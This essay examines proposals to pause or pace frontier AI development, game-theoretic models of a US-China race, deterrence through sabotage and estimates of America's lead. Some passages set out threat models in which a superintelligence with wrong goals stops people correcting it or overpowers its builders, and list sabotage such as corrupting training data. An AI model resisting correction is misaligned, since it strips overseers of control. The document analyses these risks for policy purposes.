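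How companies use their staff during a pause probably matters as much as how long it lasts. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company which stops capabilities research should move those researchers to alignment and to products. Suppose a company has nine people working on capabilities for every one on alignment. Moving one of the nine would double its alignment team while reducing its capabilities staff by only a ninth. The gain in alignment research would be smaller, since people are not interchangeable, but a company that merely waited would gain much less.

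### Objections to slowing down

One objection is that safety researchers need the newest models. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies this, since a pause in 2023 would have kept researchers from the models he now calls a gold mine. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes Anthropic's plan, as an outsider sees it, as a race to build roughly human-level AI that can help with alignment research. If that plan is right, slowing down would also delay the AI that is likely to be the best safety researcher available.

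This objection is stronger against a long pause than against pacing, under which companies would keep training new models. Researchers also have plenty of work to do on current models. METR, for example, had more transcripts than its staff could read. And an AI good enough to do alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too, so building it quickly could start the acceleration that researchers wanted time to prepare for.

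Another objection is that chips would pile up during a pause and progress would jump when it ended. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and better methods triple what companies get out of each chip. Normal progress is then twelvefold a year. If everyone stops training and research for a year but keeps buying chips, the first model afterwards can use four times as much compute. That makes up for

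log 4 / log 12 ≈ 56%

of the lost progress. A 12-month pause would delay AI by only about five months in the long run. The sudden jump might also skip the intermediate models that could have given researchers a warning.

The numbers are illustrative, but the problem is real. A pause would still have some value, because researchers would have a full year in which nobody trained a stronger model. Governments could then raise the permitted size of training runs gradually, and companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. Pacing causes a smaller jump because training never stops.

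The same reasoning shows why a pause has to cover research as well as training. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates the delay, but even a delay several times longer would be very short.

Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, takes this seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The participants in ChinaTalk's discussion considered how an 18-month pause would delay cancer cures.

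Suppose, generously, that more advanced AI would save 30 million lives a year. During an 18-month delay, 45 million people would die whom it could have saved. That would be a terrible loss, equal to a little over half of one per cent of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about half a percentage point. Anyone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that should reject the delay on these numbers. If the risk is 10%, the delay would need to remove only about a twentieth of it.

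The actual loss would probably be smaller, because existing models would remain in use. Rodriguez argues that today's AI could still transform science and medicine, and that companies have barely begun to use it.

### The case for a full halt

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes reactions ranging from suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock-market listing to calls to stop the technology entirely. Amodei's motives are weak evidence about whether he is right, but the demand to stop directly challenges his argument.

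The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that Amodei would slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison works well if a single mistake would be fatal, but less well if the fog clears as the car moves, which is roughly what Amodei believes when he says that newer models teach researchers more.

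In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt, explain why they expect a mistake with superintelligence to be fatal. Developers train AI systems without designing their goals piece by piece, so they can't be sure what goals a system will end up with. They can notice a mistake in a weak system and try again, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could stop them from correcting it, so the first attempt would have to succeed. A careful company that didn't know how to succeed would eventually cause the same disaster as a reckless one, only a little later.

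MIRI's Harlan Stewart had already criticised Amodei's previous essay on these risks. Shapira's recorded conversation *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* includes the complaint that Amodei was moving the range of acceptable opinion in the wrong direction. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small.

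Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, far more than the American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as America could without losing. He also doubts that milder measures would gain much time. He estimates that requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

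The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. It taught researchers a lot and did limited damage, as Amodei would hope, but it also surprised one of the experts who investigated it. Researchers who are still surprised by current models have little basis for promising that a year or two will be enough. That is a strong argument for a longer slowdown, though it doesn't show that superintelligence can't be made safe.

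A worldwide halt would be very hard to arrange. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats feasibility as one of the main difficulties, especially between countries. But it points out that governments have made efforts on this scale when they had the political will. AI could create that will as it starts to transform the world.

People who want a worldwide halt disagree about what a company should do before there is one. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, in which case the world would need companies that care about alignment. He therefore opposes telling such companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Irving suggests a compromise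 in which one company stops, encourages the others to follow and starts again if they don't. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

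## When does racing make the racer worse off?

Irving's compromise makes sense only if a company gains by stopping when its rivals stop and loses by stopping when they don't. Countries may be in the same position, or in a worse one where each gains by racing whatever the other does. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to tell these cases apart and to test version C, the claim that a country has to slow down to win.

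### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a shorter sentence whatever the other suspect does. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). People who think the AI race is unavoidable usually have this game in mind. They think America might like both countries to stop, but would rather build superintelligence whether China stops or not.

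The stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter will go after the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and settle for a rabbit if he doesn't. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing only his own choice.

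If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each country will want to cheat on an agreement even when it knows the other is complying. If it is a stag hunt, each will want to comply as long as it is confident that the other will.

### An example with three regimes

Suppose two rivals each choose to race or to slow down. If no catastrophe happens, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If one does, each gets −*D*, whoever caused it. A rival's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning without a catastrophe, minus *D* times the chance of a catastrophe.

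| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning if there is none | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30% | 50% | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3*D* = 35 − 0.3*D* |
| Both slow down | 5% | 50% | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05*D* = 47.5 − 0.05*D* |
| It races alone | 20% | 90% | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2*D* = 72 − 0.2*D* |
| Its rival races alone | 20% | 10% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*D* = 8 − 0.2*D* |

If the other side slows down, racing pays when 72 − 0.2*D* is more than 47.5 − 0.05*D*, which is true when *D* is below about 163. If the other side races, racing pays when 35 − 0.3*D* is more than 8 − 0.2*D*, which is true when *D* is below 270. This gives three regimes:

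| Cost of catastrophe | Both race | Both slow down | Lone racer | Its rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 100 (below 163) | 5 | 42.5 | 52 | −12 | Racing is always better: a prisoner's dilemma |
| *D* = 200 (163 to 270) | −25 | 37.5 | 32 | −32 | Both racing and both slowing are stable: a stag hunt |
| *D* = 300 (above 270) | −55 | 32.5 | 12 | −52 | Slowing is always better |

The numbers are invented, and the dispute over AI is largely about which regime applies. Aschenbrenner fears that losing would mean permanent dictatorship. If that is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, *D* is small and racing is the better choice. MIRI's researchers expect a race to kill everyone, so they would put both *D* and the risks much higher. If all the risks were half as large, the two thresholds would rise to 430 and 670.

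In this example, both countries are always worse off if they both race than if they both slow down. But version C, that a country should slow down even if its rival doesn't, is true only when *D* is above 270. Between 163 and 270, a country should slow down only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and the worse a catastrophe would be, the less confident it has to be. At *D* = 200, it has to think there is at least a 56% chance that its rival will slow down, and at *D* = 250, a 14% chance is enough.

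### How competition wears down safety

Rivals rarely face a simple choice between racing and slowing down, because they can also cut corners by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success, which corresponds to *D* = 0 in the example above.

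Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

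(If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.) With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to one half, both choose complete safety. Reducing hostility can therefore improve safety as much as reducing the number of competitors.

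Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals, the risk rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. The risk is also two thirds if both teams know each other's capabilities. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

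When all teams have full information, safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect to gain at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. A larger lead therefore lets the leader choose more safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

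This supports Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's idea of the lead as a safety margin. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from finishing further ahead. Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that a real government might prefer to keep its lead.

### Whether greater danger makes rivals more careful

Recent models differ on whether rivals slow down when a catastrophe becomes more likely or would be worse, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about what a country gains by holding back.

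Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that danger encourages countries to hold back. They assume that a country that wins by racing to superintelligence faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins faces none. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much of the benefit the winner takes and how predictable the technology is. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

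When the racers are equally capable and the winner takes everything, their formulas give the same three regimes as the example above. If the technology is fairly predictable, racing is the only stable outcome until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing is always better only when that ratio is above about 8.9. With more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory.

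Roussel and colleagues also find a fourth possibility, which they call "subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both sides raced or both paused. It should pause, even alone, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe victory would be good. The laggard keeps racing until a catastrophe would be about 3.7 times as bad as that. In between, the leader pauses and still wins about two thirds of the time. This is uncomfortably close to what Americans worry about, although the leader still does better by pausing than by racing.

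Abraham and colleagues get a less hopeful result because they assume that if either country accelerates, both suffer the full expected harm. Their model has a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but no case where slowing down is better whatever the rival does. If a rival is already racing, a country that slows down gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. Applying their assumption to the worked example has the same effect. If a lone racer creates a 30% risk instead of 20%, mutual restraint becomes stable once *D* is above 62, but no value of *D* makes it sensible to slow down while the rival races.

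*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a still bleaker model, in which the follower in a race to AGI faces certain doom, so countries take the slim chance of survival that comes with being first. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy their systems. The model has a "suicide region", the conditions in which rational countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. It can grow without countries becoming more reckless, because a worse catastrophe turns more of the same deployment decisions into expected losses.

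So version C depends heavily on whether one country's restraint makes that country safer. This is plausible if each country's risk comes mainly from its own systems, or if a rival under less pressure takes more care. It is much less plausible if an uncontrolled Chinese system would be just as deadly to Americans and China would race at the same speed whatever the US did.

Timing can also affect whether companies pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research. In one pattern of play, equally capable companies both pause if they are slightly beyond the safe point, but race if they are far beyond it. This is probably because each further step adds less danger than the last, so a company far beyond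 that point has less to gain by stopping.

Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. Rivals that expect to meet many times can deter each other from cheating by threatening to race later. That threat weakens once AGI seems close, because its arrival ends the game and little time is left to retaliate. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to save the slowdown for the final stretch, when America might find it harder to get China to join.

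Knowing a rival's progress can also help in a race that lasts for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A company that can't see what its rival is doing can't reward it for slowing down. This only seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the teams in their model choose once and can't react to one another.

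### Slowing the race or calling it off

In the worked example, someone still wins the race after both sides slow down. Other writers treat restraint as ending the race, which makes cooperation more attractive because neither side has to lose.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest version. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A country that builds it alone gets a prize *W* or, with probability *p*, a catastrophe costing *D*. It should hold back if

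*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk above 10% is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. If a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, the risk has to be above 50%. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect these thresholds, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. One commenter objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing might value winning very highly. That would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

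Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs used to justify a race also imply that racing is self-defeating. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from them.

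The first danger is war. If an American project threatened to leave China defenceless, China would have good reason to attack it. China might not attack if it failed to see what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. America might try to hide the project, but its data centres and power supply would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for America to spare any time for safety.

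The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. To give a decisive advantage before anyone else caught up, it would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, even if America kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower Congress and the courts and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

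I think the argument about war is the strongest of these, because it relies only on what supporters of a race already believe. The argument about control is weaker because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that it would be more dangerous in a race, but not that the danger outweighs the benefits of winning. Their argument also doesn't apply to anyone who only wants America to keep a general lead in technology, as they acknowledge.

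Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how much depends on China's response. In it, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, it should build. Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could lower the 20%, and that verification would not have to be perfect because both countries would much prefer mutual restraint to a race.

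This reply works best if governments care more about security than dominance. In the worked example, if *D* is 0, losing is as bad as a catastrophe and racing alone is worth 72. If mutual restraint left both countries secure, neither would want to break the agreement if each valued that security at 80, but both would if they valued it at only 50. A lasting ban on superintelligence could offer that kind of security, but pacing only delays the day when somebody wins the prize.

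The size of the lead also affects this choice. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should. On this view, America had a reason to race less because DeepSeek had caught up with American companies.

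Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely when rivals are level, because a small increase in speed can then decide who wins. Level rivals can also have the most to gain from a truce, but each has the strongest temptation to break it.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI might have "momentum", so that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. They answer that a step is worth least when rivals are level, and that the other side can match it. This holds if the other side can match it quickly. But if recursive self-improvement could turn one unmatched step into an unbeatable lead, the first step would be very valuable because of what it led to.

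### Why a losing rival might attack first

A country that can't win the race might still be able to stop it by attacking its rival's project. At *D* = 200 in the worked example, a country whose rival races alone expects −32, while mutual restraint would be worth 37.5. If an attack were certain to stop the project and restore mutual restraint, the country would gain from attacking as long as its losses from damage and retaliation were below 69.5. A larger *D* makes attacking even more attractive, because the attacker fears the rival's failure as well as its success.

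In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that this threat could keep the peace. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A country that wanted to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished, so it wouldn't try. They believe the great powers are already in this situation. They doubt a voluntary moratorium would work, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check that everyone had stopped.

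Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting training data or bribing staff to tamper with a model. If that failed, a country could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and workers could still betray it. To keep the threats from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would respond to each step, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

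In the worked example, the threat of attack could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At *D* = 100, a country gains 9.5 by racing alone instead of joining in restraint. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will respond with an attack that ends the project, restores mutual restraint and leaves the racer 30 worse off than if it had never raced. The expected loss from an attack is 7.5, slightly more than the 7.1 the racer expects to gain from the three-in-four chance of no attack, so it does better to join in restraint.

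But each side has to recognise a dangerous project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sufficient visibility and ability to sabotage as conditions for stability. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a data centre may look the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or designing a more powerful model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two of them could easily disagree about who is ahead. One might attack a harmless project, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

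Better security could also make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same researchers, supports deterrence but warns that AI projects may become very hard to hack or infiltrate. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes. The tighter security that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want against theft would probably make quiet sabotage harder too.

A losing country also might not be desperate enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China could lose the AI race and still deter an invasion. But leaders who merely feared losing their deterrent might act rashly in a crisis.

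The historical record of sabotage is mixed too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Sabotage might delay a rival in an AI race, but it seems a poor basis for a pause that has to last.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player with clear goals. But American companies also race against one another, and a president has to think about the next election. A slowdown could therefore be in America's interest but against the interests of the people who would have to order it.

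In most of the models, the players also agree about the danger, but real governments may not. If America thought *D* was 300 and China thought it was 100, America would slow down and China would race. By its own estimate, America would expect −52 from slowing down, slightly better than −55 from racing. An agreement might therefore require China to become more worried about AI, as well as more confident that America would comply.

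Many of the models offer only two choices, so we can learn little from them about pacing. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a middle course is sensible under some conditions, but they haven't modelled it. Abraham and colleagues note that a country that accelerates might have small accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up moving more slowly.

The most important omission may be what followers gain from the leader's work. The worked example assumes that a lone racer wins 90% of the time. A country that relies on copying its rival's models might do much worse alone. If a lone racer won only 70% of the time, the thresholds would fall from 163 and 270 to about 57 and 110. Slowing down would then be the better choice, even if the rival kept racing, as long as the loss from defeat to catastrophe was slightly larger than the loss from victory to defeat.

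## How large is the American lead, and what is it made of?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably six or seven months behind the best American models on the market, and perhaps nine months behind those that American companies had not yet released. American companies also had far more compute, and more users and revenue. How much China copies is one of the hardest things about the American lead to measure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if nobody could distil American ones.

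### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have matched American models' scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period has been American.

The measured lead over any one model can depend heavily on the choice of dates. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025. The first American model to score that high was o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Qwen3 came seven months after the announcement and three months after the release. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3 also spans six points, from 142 to 148, which is about as much as the best American models improved between March and August 2025. The average is more reliable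 than any single comparison.

Another figure from Epoch AI looks more worrying for the United States. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the frontier. This is not a direct measure of the Chinese gap, although Chinese companies release most of their best models this way. It also covers only 2026, while the seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023. Both figures could be right if China gained ground early in the year.

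British government tests suggest that the American lead has shrunk, at least in hacking. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* says the tests covered finding software flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out longer cyberattacks without help, so they are weak evidence about other abilities. The Beijing company Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model, released in July, is comparable to the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

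The most recent estimates are slightly larger. In October an Economist article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, put the gap at three to six months. At the end of November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that the gap could grow to nine months. In December 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. A widening gap would make sense, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent American chips and distil American models. But these estimates use different tests and models, so the change could be noise.

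Some reports give the lead as a percentage of test scores, which makes it sound tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* takes its 6% figure from Bloomberg's research arm. These percentages can't be converted into months. If one model scores 98% on a test and another scores 95%, the weaker one might need a few weeks or a year to catch up. When a test is nearly solved, the leader has little room to pull further ahead. On Artificial Analysis's index, which covers a wide range of tests, Tom's Hardware found the best American model at 65 points in November and the best Chinese one at 47, which is 28% lower.

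The estimates in months have a different weakness. They measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap matters more to a country that wants to use its lead to pause, but it depends on how fast China will move. If China is six and a half months behind and keeps up the American pace, it will need six and a half months to reach today's frontier. If it can manage only half that pace without new American models to copy, it will need 13 months.

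### What companies keep secret

All these figures are based on public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. An analysis that ChinaTalk published in December 2026 therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The two-month adjustment is a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check.

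Companies can hide a model more easily than they can protect the ideas behind it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that rivals learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the papers about it and hiring the people who built it.

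Ideas may also be leaking faster than before. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that open models match the first closed model of each generation in half the time they needed in the previous one. The distance to the newest closed model can still stay the same, because the leader keeps improving while others copy its first model.

### Why estimates of the compute lead differ

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models, but estimates of it vary widely. AI Futures Project compares the advanced chips in each country. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the compute researcher Lennart Heim, compares total national capacity. Its text puts the American advantage at roughly tenfold, though its chart implies a smaller one. IFP compares only the top laboratories.

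| American advantage | What the figure counts | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips in each country (75% and 15% of the world's total), smuggled ones included | 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| 6.4 to 1 | Total compute in each country, from the chart (77% and 12%) | 2025 | RAND |
| About 10 to 1 | Total compute in each country, from the text | 2025 | RAND |
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | 2026 | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
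| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | 2026 | 80,000 Hours |

80,000 Hours also uses the 16 to 1 figure, but applies it to the two countries as a whole. This is probably IFP's estimate, described more loosely.

The American lead in compute can be larger between individual laboratories than between countries. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, a ratio of about 15 to 1. The ratio between the United States and China was 5 to 1. The ratio between laboratories matters more for who trains the best model, while the ratio between countries matters more for how much AI each economy can run.

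But China could shrink the first ratio without getting any new chips. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese government puts two thirds of the country's compute into one national project, which then has 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15–20%, so the American advantage falls to between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. Relying on the 16 to 1 figure means assuming that China's chips will stay divided among competing companies.

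The figure also includes a lot of compute that China does not control. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of them in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. If the United States closed the rental market to them, the ratio would rise. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

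### Why compute may matter more than the best model

Heim thinks compute is a better measure of the lead than the quality of the best model. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still build a competitive one. He compares chips to factories. A manufacturer with one factory may make an excellent product, but it can't make as many units, try out as many new products or cut its costs as far as a rival with ten.

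Heim asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees". A country with ten times the compute can put roughly ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, robotics or AI research itself, and the gains build up over time. He expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025 and told Washington not to panic when that happened, but they didn't catch up. The best Chinese model ended the year at 145 points on Epoch's index, and the best American one at 154. This doesn't weaken his main argument, which is about an advantage that would last even if the models were equally good. But the argument assumes that each country's models need about the same amount of compute to do the same work, and Chinese companies have tried hard to make theirs run on less compute.

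China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. Qian argues that neither advantage will change the balance soon. Spare electricity doesn't help without chips to use it, and many of those researchers work in America. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's supposed data advantage is also weak, since companies in both countries train on largely the same internet.

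AI Futures Project goes further and argues that even two to four times as much talent would barely help China. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times as fast, because researchers run out of compute for their experiments. But if the returns to talent diminished at a constant rate, a fourfold increase would still make progress about 1.9 times as fast. Qian makes the better argument, that China doesn't currently have such an advantage.

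### Who uses American and Chinese AI

Nobody measures the lead in adoption in months, and different measures favour different countries. The United States is far ahead in revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

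China does better when customers care about price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. But it cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, so American companies sell cheap AI too.

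Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. That preference is a kind of American lead, but it did not stop him from switching. Companies can also run open-weight models on their own servers, often without paying the developer much, which helps explain how Chinese models can be so popular and still earn so little.

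### What China gains by following

With so much less compute, Chinese companies should arguably be further behind than they are. ChinaTalk's explanation is "drafting". In cycling, a rider who stays close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, the term covers all the ways a follower gains from the leader's work. Chinese companies distil American models, read American research and copy methods that American companies have proved. Some also benefit from stolen secrets. They can save money by waiting, because the specialised data and practice tasks that American companies buy at a premium often cost much less a few months later.

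IFP has tried to work out how much distillation, the best-known kind of drafting, is worth. Its calculation, as ChinaTalk describes it, has four steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation experiments, such as those DeepSeek carried out with its R1 model, suggest that distillation wins back about 6.5 months.
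4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the gap that people actually observe.

A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. For any other ratio *R*, assuming that every doubling is worth the same,

lead from compute ≈ 3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

This fits 80,000 Hours' description of distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

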